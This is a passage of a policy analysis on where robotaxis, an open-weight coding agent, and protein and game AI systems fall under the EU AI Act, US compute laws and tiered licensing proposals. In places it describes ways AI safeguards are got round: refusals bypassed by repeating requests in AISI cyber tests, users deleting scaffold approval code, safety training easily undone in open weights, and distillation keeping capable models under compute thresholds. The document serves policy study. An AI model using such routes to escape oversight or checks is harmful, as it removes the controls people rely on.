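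International rules are moving in the same direction. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways while a person stays ready to take over, which is Level 3. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving and sent it to the UN's world forum on vehicle rules for a vote planned for June. Even if adopted then, it would be very unlikely to take effect before early 2027.

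### Why "road traffic" does not mean cars

Annex III, the list of sensitive uses, includes safety components in the management and operation of "road traffic". The European Commission reads this as covering infrastructure rather than robotaxis. Under that reading, the user must be a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems, and a member state must have formally identified it as a critical entity under a separate directive.

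On this reading, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, as is one that detects heavy loads on weak bridges, but software that only analyses traffic flow is not. A robotaxi obeys traffic lights but doesn't control them, so this entry doesn't cover it. A company that also operated a city's traffic control system could be covered, but only for that system.

The Commission's examples of high-risk AI in road traffic include a translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers and passengers. Its provider would have to meet all of the AI Act's high-risk duties, but almost none of those duties would apply directly to the provider of software that drives a car among pedestrians. The car is still much more heavily regulated because of type approval, but its position in the AI Act doesn't show this.

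### Compute

Waymo has not published the training compute of the model in its cars. But in 2025 its researchers published *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a study of models trained on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how other road users would move and to plan the car's own path. The models improved steadily with more compute, following the same kind of curve as language models, so developers have a reason to keep using more compute.

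Robotaxi driving models are far below the legal thresholds for training compute. Training a driving model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is 6% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the model would already be large for a computer that has to fit in a car and react in a fraction of a second.

A model that only drives would not be covered even if it passed the threshold, because the EU's rules apply to general-purpose models and the American state laws to foundation models, and it is neither. The case is more complicated when a driving model is built on a general one, as in EMMA, a 2024 Waymo research project that adapted Google's Gemini to driving. The duties for the general model would then fall mainly on its developer.

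The Future of Life Institute's cap of 10^27 FLOP covers narrow systems. If regulators used Aguirre's counting method for distilled models, Tier 4 could ban a robotaxi because of a much larger model that doesn't run in the car. This seems unintended, since he uses the robotaxi as an example of a product safe enough to exempt.

### When a whole fleet fails

Unlike human drivers, the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. It was being towed at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles. In December 2025 it recalled the software in about 3,000, because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Both recalls were software updates. Because the cars share software, a company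 can also repair all of them within days.

An outside event can also make a fleet fail. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The staff could not keep up with so many requests, and Waymo suspended the service. Blocked streets are dangerous if an ambulance needs to get through, but stopping is much better than driving on blindly.

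Waymo's mileage totals for March and June 2026 imply that its cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If an accidental fault in an update made them ten times as likely as human drivers to have a crash with a serious injury or death, they would have 2.1 such crashes per million miles, or about eight a week. At that rate, it would take around six weeks to reach SB 53's figure of 50, and the company or a regulator would presumably ground the fleet long before then. The crashes would also be separate events, while SB 53 requires a single incident.

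A deliberate intrusion could be worse, because an attacker could make every car drive dangerously at the same moment. An attacker who controlled 3,000 cars could pass SB 53's figure if fewer than 2% of them each killed or seriously injured one person. No attack of this kind on a robotaxi fleet seems to be publicly known. But in 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker would have to find a similar weakness in a robotaxi and then get past whatever stops a breach of one car from spreading to the rest of the fleet. The scenario is therefore plausible, but its probability is hard to estimate.

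Even then, an attack using a hijacked fleet would fit SB 53's threshold for harm better than its list of causes, because a human would be giving the orders.

The measures that reduce this risk are secure updates, separation between cars and a reliable way to stop them all. A compute threshold doesn't secure any of these, but EU vehicle law helps to, because type approval includes UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates. US federal law is weaker here because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. California, however, requires robotaxi companies to certify that their cars can detect and respond to attacks. The absence of robotaxis from the compute laws is therefore not a dangerous gap, provided that vehicle regulators address the safety of the whole fleet as well as each car.

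### The robotaxi's classification

| Scheme | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| SAE levels | Level 4 | Needing a person in the car to take over |
| Future of Life Institute | Probably Risk Tier 2 | Tier 1 if the car drives worse than an expert; Tier 4 if a larger model's compute counts and exceeds 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre's liability rule | Ordinary liability | Failing to get a safety case approved |
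| EU high-risk rules | High-risk under Article 6(1), with the substantive duties in vehicle law | Moving vehicle law from Section B to Section A of Annex I |
| EU compute rules | No duties for a model that only drives | A general-purpose model underneath |
| California, New York and Illinois compute laws | Not covered | A frontier model underneath, with the duties on its developer |

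## Where does a coding agent built on a mid-sized open model land?

Classifying the coding agent means working out who would have any duties, as well as which tier it belongs in, because it may have several makers and a user unknown to all of them. A robotaxi has an operator that regulators can easily find.

### Working out the training compute

The rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, but only for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

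Many open models are now sparse. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The model needs enough memory for all its parameters, but only the active ones use compute, so an estimate of training compute should count only those.

Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from 2025, includes a model of each type at about the right size. Alibaba trained both on about 36 trillion tokens:

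- Qwen3-32B is dense and has 32 billion parameters: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B is sparse and has about 30 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active: 6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Counting all of the sparse model's parameters by mistake would give 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about nine times too much.

| Threshold | Dense model | Sparse model |
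|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP: EU general-purpose model | 69 times the threshold | 7 times the threshold |
| 10^25 FLOP: EU systemic-risk model | 69% of it | 7% of it |
| 10^26 FLOP: frontier model in California, New York and Illinois | 7% of it | 0.7% of it |
| 10^27 FLOP: Future of Life Institute's ban | 0.7% of it | 0.07% of it |

The dense model is closer to the EU's top class than its size suggests. It would have reached that class if it had been trained on 52 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. These sums also leave out later training and the compute used to generate any training data that the developer keeps private, including data it discards, all of which the European Commission counts. Generating private data alone is unlikely to close the gap of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would have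 to write about 22 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning could close the gap alone only if it used nearly half as much compute as the original training.

A newer sparse model is further below the threshold. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an open-weight model built for coding agents, with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The model would need over 550 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, about 15 times as many as Qwen3 had, so it can be classed as below the threshold without an exact token count.

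All three models are probably general-purpose AI models under the Act. The Commission's indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, and the Commission treats code as text. A model that meets this test can still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A provider could argue that a coding model is similarly narrow, but these models can also explain, plan and answer questions in ordinary language.

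A company doesn't create a new model either when it makes a separate coding version of its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Mistral built the first Devstral Small on its own general model, Mistral Small, so the Commission would count the two as one model.

The Commission could still designate a mid-sized model as having systemic risk, but some of its criteria work poorly for open models. One is the number of registered users, which doesn't include people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

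### When a second company fine-tunes the model

Another company might download the dense model, train it further on its own code and sell the result. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission considers it one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

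For the dense model, a third is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 12 trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, which is a lot of specialised data, would take 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently pass the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

The test is relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, so a fixed limit would allow much more retraining of a small model than of a large one. But if the second company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead, which is a third of 10^23 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The dense model would reach this limit after about 170 billion tokens, and the limit is about 70 times lower than the relative test would set.

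The test applies less clearly to reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily for coding agents. The agent attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts the parameters according to which attempts succeeded. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Much of the compute goes into the attempts, which a company could argue contribute only indirectly.

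A more serious weakness is that a modification can use little compute and still make a model more dangerous. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but people with access to the parameters can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. Undoing it would take far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a modification was significant, but a company relying on the number would conclude that it had no duties.

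A company that passes the test has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company takes on the heavier duties for that class.

### The open-source exemptions

The Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from writing documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. It also exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. They must all still have a copyright policy and summarize their training data, because releasing the parameters doesn't reveal much about either.

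Publishing the parameters isn't enough to qualify. The provider must also publish information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rules out licences that:

- allow only research or non-commercial use;
- forbid redistribution;
- require an additional licence above a certain number of users;
- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

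A licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. Mistral and Alibaba released Devstral Small and the two Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restrictions.

The provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission interprets charging to include making people buy support before they can get access, and showing advertisements to users if the provider's own website is the only place to use the model. A company that sells a hosted version can presumably keep the exemption if anyone can also download the model for free.

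Whoever develops a model and uploads it to a public repository is its provider, not the company that runs the repository. A developer outside the EU can avoid this role by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then puts the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. With the exclusion, the model would probably also lose its open-source exemptions, because people in the EU would no longer be free to use it.

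The scaffold has an exemption of its own. Article 2(12) takes AI systems under free and open-source licences out of the Act, unless they are high-risk, engage in a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules. For an agent that does general software work, the main duties are therefore:

| Who | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Maker of the open-weight model | Copyright policy and public summary of training data |
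| Company that fine-tunes it with less than a third of the original compute | None as a model provider |
| Maker of an open-source scaffold | None, apart from any transparency duties |
| Person who runs the two together | None of the duties for models or for high-risk systems |

None of the parties listed in this table has to test what the agent can do before releasing or running it. According to Legal 500, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it could fine this model's provider only for breaching the rules on copyright and the training data summary.

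### Software work and the high-risk list

General software work isn't on the EU's list of sensitive uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal briefing, summarises the list as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. If someone used the agent to write a program that ranks job applicants, that program would be high-risk, but the agent's intended purpose would still be writing software.

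This changes if a vendor sells the agent for a listed use. For example, a vendor might start marketing an agent that reviews programmers' code changes as a way to score those programmers for their annual appraisals. Evaluating people's performance at work is a listed use. Selling the agent to a water company as a safety component of its control system would have the same effect.

The vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had written neither the model nor the scaffold, and the open-source exemption for systems would no longer apply. As with the hiring screener, the system would remain high-risk even if every action required approval or the work were divided among several agents.

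The Act's open-source exemption frees the model's maker from writing documentation for companies like this vendor, but the rule on written agreements with high-risk providers still covers open-source general-purpose models. The maker could therefore owe technical help to a vendor it has never dealt with.

### How well mid-sized open agents write software

Developers commonly measure coding agents with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the codebase and a description of the problem, edits the code, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it hasn't seen. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparse model in the sums above, and compared the resulting agent with others:

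| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, without agent training | 9.0% |
| SWE-TRACE, 4 billion parameters | 38.9% |
| SWE-Lego-32B, in the OpenHands scaffold | 52.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 58.4% |
| SWE-TRACE, 30 billion parameters | 63.5% |
| The same, with extra compute at run time | 71.2% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% |

So a model that a well-equipped hobbyist could run at home solved more of these problems than o3, one of OpenAI's best models in early 2025. With extra computation, it came within three points of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading closed model from late 2025. All the agents except SWE-Lego used the same simple scaffold. This makes the comparison fairer, although some models may suit it better than others.

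The SWE-TRACE results are self-reported. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of its problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training makes scores too high and faulty tests make them too low, so small differences between agents don't mean much. But these faults are unlikely to explain the whole increase from 9% to over 60%.

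Fixing a described fault is also only part of a programmer's job. Someone has already found the problem, and there are tests to check the solution. An agent that does well at this may be much worse at deciding what to build, or at keeping a large project in order for months.

### The cyber gap

AISI tested how well an agent could attack a network, which coding scores don't show. It used two of the leading open-weight models of 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

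The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or working out what compiled code does. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on tasks ranging from the easiest to expert level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The longer figure comes mainly from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, involving about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyber even when it was new. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it comes from few simulations. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a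 particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

The simulated networks had no defenders or alarms, so the attacks were easier than real ones would be. But AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI only had to repeat the request a few times. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

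A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that the gap may not keep shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models in offensive cyber tasks. Those American models had already made large advances in spring 2026, and AISI had warned that open models might not match these as quickly.

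This is only indirect evidence about mid-sized models, because both open models AISI tested are probably much larger than the one considered here. AISI doesn't give their sizes, but GLM-5, an earlier release in the same series as GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's V3 had 671 billion. It is reasonable to expect a mid-sized agent to be further behind than 4 to 7 months, but these tests don't measure how much further.

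Sorting by compute could put one of the open models best able to attack a network in the same EU class as a model that fits on a desktop computer. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is almost the same as Qwen3-32B and below the EU's threshold. Later training would add to this total, and GLM-5.2 may have used more compute.

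### Risk Tier 2 or Risk Tier 3?

The coding agent has strong autonomy by the Future of Life Institute's definition, because its makers designed it to work unsupervised until it judges that the task is finished.

Generality is harder to judge, but the case for strong generality seems better than the case against it, particularly for a model like Qwen3-32B, which its developer didn't restrict to coding. Software can do most things that people do with a computer, so the same agent can analyse a spreadsheet, build a website or operate another program through the terminal. The language model inside it can also still discuss history. A developer could argue against strong generality on the grounds that the agent only writes software and the model was specially trained for it.

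Whether the agent is narrow or general affects the test for intelligence, since only a general system has to match experts across a broad range of tasks. If the agent is narrow, its coding results make a reasonable case for strong intelligence, because it solved more problems than o3, the Institute's example of a model with that trait. If the agent is general, coding results aren't enough. The Institute chose o3 for its science as well as its reasoning, and a score for fixing Python programs doesn't measure skill in chemistry.

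On either view the agent has two strong traits, autonomy plus intelligence or autonomy plus generality, and belongs in Tier 2. To reach Tier 3, it would have to be both general and expert at many different things. The definition doesn't rule out treating software development as a broad range of tasks, since it includes databases, security, graphics and much else. Coding skill would then count towards both generality and intelligence. That seems too generous, because it would rate a programming specialist as highly as o3 on both traits.

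If autonomy is treated as a setting, the agent is no longer strongly autonomous when its scaffold asks a person to approve every command. It then drops from Tier 2 to Tier 1, where the duties are lighter. OpenHands has such a mode, but the user can switch it off. With any open-source scaffold, the user can also delete the code that asks for approval. The agent then returns to Tier 2 without the lab or any authority knowing.

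The provider of a closed model could enforce the approval step on its own servers. With an open model, each user decides whether to switch approvals on, and the tier would depend on that decision. It therefore makes more sense to treat autonomy as a capability, which would keep the agent in Tier 2 whatever the user decides.

The system is far from Tier 4 in both respects. The dense model uses about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP to produce a token. At 100 tokens per second each, about 15 million copies would have to run at once to reach the Institute's speed limit.

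The Institute doesn't say who would submit the risk estimate for Tier 2 when the model and the scaffold come from different makers. The lab that made the model is the easiest to find, but it can't know what tools each user will connect. Under Aguirre's liability rule, the agent qualifies automatically for the compute safe harbour, so even a Tier 3 version would face only ordinary liability.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

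The coding agent is a good test of compute thresholds because it is capable but well below most of them. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. Smaller models keep overtaking larger, older ones because developers find better data, training methods and ways to run a finished model. The relationship between compute and risk therefore changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to track. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

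The *SWE-TRACE* results fit Hooker's argument. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter coding version took at least 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The newer sparse model took about a fifth as much, and after fine-tuning it solved seven times as many problems. Some of the difference comes from training the newer model specifically to act as an agent, which also supports her argument because such fine-tuning adds little to the compute total.

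In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination, but not as the sole basis for deciding what safety measures a model needs. Compute suits that role because it generally rises with capability, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Compute thresholds also spare small companies, because reaching them is expensive. On the Commission's assumptions about the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about $11 million at $2 an hour.

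The European Commission similarly calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable measure at present, partly because the many companies that have to classify their models need something simple to check. The Commission may use benchmarks in future.

Hooker and her opponents would both supplement compute with other measures. They disagree mainly about whether a poor filter is better than none. Compute still seems adequate for finding the most advanced models of a particular year, because the leading companies continue to use the most of it. It is much worse at finding every model above a fixed level of danger, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

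In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if developers improve their systems mainly by letting them compute for longer on each task. Training thresholds would then miss much of the improvement. SWE-TRACE's gain of nearly eight points from extra work at run time is a small example. Adding even a very long job to the training total would barely change it. If the dense model processed 100 million tokens, as AISI allowed in its simulated attacks, it would use about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of its training compute.

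Ord adds that this trend could make open-weight models less important, because someone who downloads the parameters still has to pay for the computation. That limit is reassuring about a model that needs a data centre to perform well, but much less so about one with 3 billion active parameters.

Distillation is another way to stay below a compute threshold, because a small model acquires some of a larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, 2025) lists this kind of reuse, along with fine-tuning and heavy computation at run time, among the techniques that could keep capable models under a legal threshold.

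The European Commission's counting rules allow this loophole. A developer doesn't have to count the compute that trained the larger model, and must count the compute used to generate training data only if the data is private. The Commission exempts public data because a developer may not be able to tell synthetic data from other public text. But developers are now publishing synthetic data specifically for distillation. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), for instance, is a public collection of step-by-step records of coding agents at work. Anyone can train a small model on these records, and the compute that produced them doesn't count towards the small model's total. Aguirre's method, which counts every calculation that affected an output, would include it, but a developer who downloaded the records would have no easy way to find out how much compute that was.

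Distillation may not copy all of a teacher model's abilities, however. The Decoder suggests it as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness in offensive cyber tasks. A student model that learns mostly what its teacher demonstrates could do well on common tasks but fail on the hardest exploits. Small distilled agents would then be less dangerous than their coding scores indicate. Test results for one model can't confirm this hypothesis.

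Heim and Koessler's defence also depends on further scrutiny after the filter. For a model above the threshold, the EU requires evaluations and a risk assessment. Below it, the Commission can designate a model, but no one has to produce the test results that would justify doing so. For the coding agent, regulators depend on outsiders such as AISI choosing to run the tests, and by then people may have downloaded thousands of copies.

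### The coding agent's classification

| Scheme | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute rules | General-purpose model without systemic risk, and most duties lifted if it is open-source | Designation by the Commission, or training compute above 10^25 FLOP |
| California, New York and Illinois compute laws | Not covered | About 14 times as much compute as the dense model used |
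| EU high-risk rules | Not high-risk | Selling the agent for a listed use |
| Future of Life Institute | Probably Risk Tier 2 | Tier 3 if it is both general and expert at a broad range of tasks; Tier 1 while a person approves each action, if autonomy is a setting |
| Aguirre's liability rule | Ordinary liability | Exceeding the compute limits of the safe harbour |

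## Where do narrow superhuman protein and game systems land?

AlphaFold and MuZero differ mainly in how dangerous their subjects are. Knowledge about proteins can help people make toxins and pathogens as well as medicines, while a strong move in Go can't hurt anyone. A tier scheme that tracks potential harm should therefore rank AlphaFold at least as high as MuZero. The Future of Life Institute's scheme ranks AlphaFold lower, and the rules based on compute and use mostly don't cover either system.

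### Why the game system gets the higher tier

The Future of Life Institute puts AlphaFold in Risk Tier 1 because it is strong only in intelligence. It doesn't assign MuZero a tier, but it lists MuZero as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. Two strong traits would put MuZero in Tier 2, the same tier as o3.

AlphaFold would therefore need only a safety audit, while MuZero would need an approved estimate of the risk of major harm. That estimate would be easy to write, since the risk from a board game is about zero. But a system with so little risk shouldn't be in that tier.

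These systems are classified as narrow because generality depends on breadth and the ability to learn new tasks. MuZero mastered many games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and the chess network can't play Go. The general part of MuZero is its learning algorithm, which engineers can apply to a new game.

Each of those networks is narrow by Aguirre's description of narrow AI, which is trained for one task or a small set of tasks, such as chess, and needs retraining for anything new. He also calls AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, "capable but narrow". Yet his tier table repeats the Institute's list, with MuZero among the general systems.

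If retraining counts towards generality, AlphaFold is somewhat general too. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes how researchers adapted AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, to predict the shapes of complexes made of several proteins and whether changing a single amino acid in a human protein would disrupt its function. These tasks are distinct, but they all concern proteins. MuZero has also been useful outside games. In 2022 DeepMind adapted it to choose compression settings for YouTube videos, which reduced the data needed by about 4% on average.

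A better definition would count only what a trained model can do without further changes to its parameters. GPT-4 would still be general, because it can attempt a new task from a written description. A MuZero network would no longer count as general, so it would have one strong trait and join AlphaFold in Tier 1. This definition has the drawback of ignoring how easily someone could retrain a system for another purpose, but the retrained network would be a new system, and regulators could classify it when someone built it.

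Fixing the definition of generality may not be enough, because MuZero could also count as autonomous. The definition of autonomy joins many-step tasks and real-world actions with "and/or", so many steps alone can be enough. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, and MuZero plays every move without help. Under a literal reading of the Institute's definitions, MuZero would then have all three strong traits and fall in Tier 3. With the better definition of generality, it would still have two and stay in Tier 2.

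The Institute surely doesn't intend this, since it doesn't list MuZero among its autonomous systems. Its examples, such as vehicles and trading bots, all have consequences outside the computer. If the definition required such consequences, game systems would lose the trait and MuZero would be in Tier 1. Both definitions would therefore have to change for the two systems to share a tier, and no change to either would put AlphaFold higher, because the count of traits doesn't reflect the difference between proteins and board games.

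Aguirre's version of Tier 1 handles protein and game systems better, because authorities could ask for a safety case for a protein system and not for a chess program.

### Aguirre's exception for virology

Aguirre also suggests an exception to the count. In a note to his proposal for tiered licences, he writes that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". By the count alone, it would belong in Tier 1 with the bird-identification app and the chess program, because its only strong trait is intelligence. He explains that his scheme bases scrutiny on general capability, but that some especially risky uses should get more.

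The exception is sensible, but it is only a note and leaves a regulator with several decisions. Aguirre doesn't specify which higher tier he means. Tier 2 would require a limit on the risk of major harm, and that risk is hard to estimate for rare, deliberate misuse. A car company can count crashes, but there is no comparable record of attacks with engineered viruses.

It is also unclear which systems count as virology systems. A chatbot that answers a virologist's questions as well as a colleague could would presumably qualify. A model that predicts how a virus will respond to a drug might too, although its developers may have built it to help doctors. A general protein model is harder to classify, because the same knowledge applies to viral proteins and to enzymes in washing powder. AlphaFold would probably not be covered, since virology is only one of many fields that use it.

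Aguirre's liability rule also lacks the exception. A narrow, passive system qualifies for two of his safe harbours, and most biological models are small enough to qualify for a third, which is based on compute. The developer of an expert virology system would therefore have to meet stricter safety standards but would face only ordinary liability for any harm it caused.

Developers can combine general and specialised abilities in one system. Aguirre expects some to spend half of a compute budget on a general model and the other half on making it excellent at a few things. A virology system built this way might count as both general and expert, which would put it in Tier 2 without any exception. The exception matters most for smaller, specialised models, which are also the ones universities and small companies can afford to build.

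### How much compute these systems used

AlphaFold needed very little compute. Aguirre puts it at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP based on his estimate for GPT-4. Calculating from the training hardware gives a higher figure for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Each core can do about 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so at 40% of peak speed the total is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 15, but both are far below every legal threshold.

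Game systems can use much more training compute, because they generate their own training data by playing. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go only by playing against itself, took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3, released three years later, took only about 1.5 times as much. There seems to be no equally firm figure for MuZero.

The largest biological models learn patterns from very large collections of sequences and can generate new ones, whereas AlphaFold predicts one property of a protein. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, generates proteins, and Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, generates DNA. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold.

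The usual rule of thumb works for these models if each amino acid or letter of DNA counts as a token. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model, has 100 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| System | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
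|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 2 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.2% to 3% |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | About 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Twice |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 times |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | About 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 times |
| Evo 2 (2025) | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 22 times |

None of these models reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk or the American states' higher threshold for frontier models. Compute also ranks this pair in the wrong order of risk. AlphaGo Zero, which can't do any harm, used between about 70 and 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaFold.

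Biological models could grow past the thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the largest protein and DNA language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, although the data fit anything from 2-fold to 6-fold. At 3.7-fold a year, a successor to Evo 2 would have passed 10^25 FLOP in spring 2026, but that doesn't seem to have happened. Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, puts the top of the reported range at about 10^24 FLOP, two orders of magnitude below frontier training runs.

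### Why 10^23 FLOP does not make a model general-purpose

Four of the five systems in the table exceed 10^23 FLOP, the training compute threshold in the EU's test for a general-purpose AI model. To meet the test, a model must also generate language, or produce images or video from text. According to the European Commission, the test includes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output does.

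The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include an example very close to AlphaGo Zero, in which a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model specifically to play chess or video games. That is ten times the compute required for a general-purpose model, but the model fails the test if it produces none of the listed kinds of output. Its narrow range of tasks confirms that it isn't general-purpose. So the EU would treat a MuZero network as narrow, while the Future of Life Institute treats MuZero as general.

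The Commission also gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to simulate weather or physical systems, which fails the test for the same reasons. AlphaFold resembles this model because it calculates a physical structure from a sequence of amino acids. Its training compute is also below the threshold, so it fails both parts of the test.

The guidelines have no biological example, so the classification of ESM3 and Evo 2 is somewhat uncertain. Both were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and both generate strings of letters, so DNA may seem to count as text, as computer code does. The Commission's reason for focusing on language suggests that DNA doesn't count, because a person can't ask Evo 2 a question in DNA and get an explanation back.

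Even if DNA did count as text, the model could still be too narrow. Under the guidelines, a song generator that can only make music isn't general-purpose, even though singing lyrics is a form of speech. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats that the compute figure is "not an absolute rule": a model above it may not be general-purpose, and a model below it may be.

There is still a reasonable case that ESM3 and Evo 2 count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting hidden parts of the data. Both models fit that description well. Biologists also use them for many different jobs, from designing enzymes to judging whether a mutation causes disease.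 Epoch AI's survey classes both as "general-purpose", although it means general within biology. A judge could give the recital more weight than the Commission's guidelines.

Whether Evo 2 counts as a general-purpose model matters little at present, because the duties for such models below 10^25 FLOP don't require a developer to check whether the model could help someone design a pathogen. Only the systemic-risk class requires that kind of assessment, and only general-purpose models can be in it. If Evo 2 is too narrow to be general-purpose, the Commission can't place it in that class, however dangerous a future version might be.

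### The American reporting line for biological models

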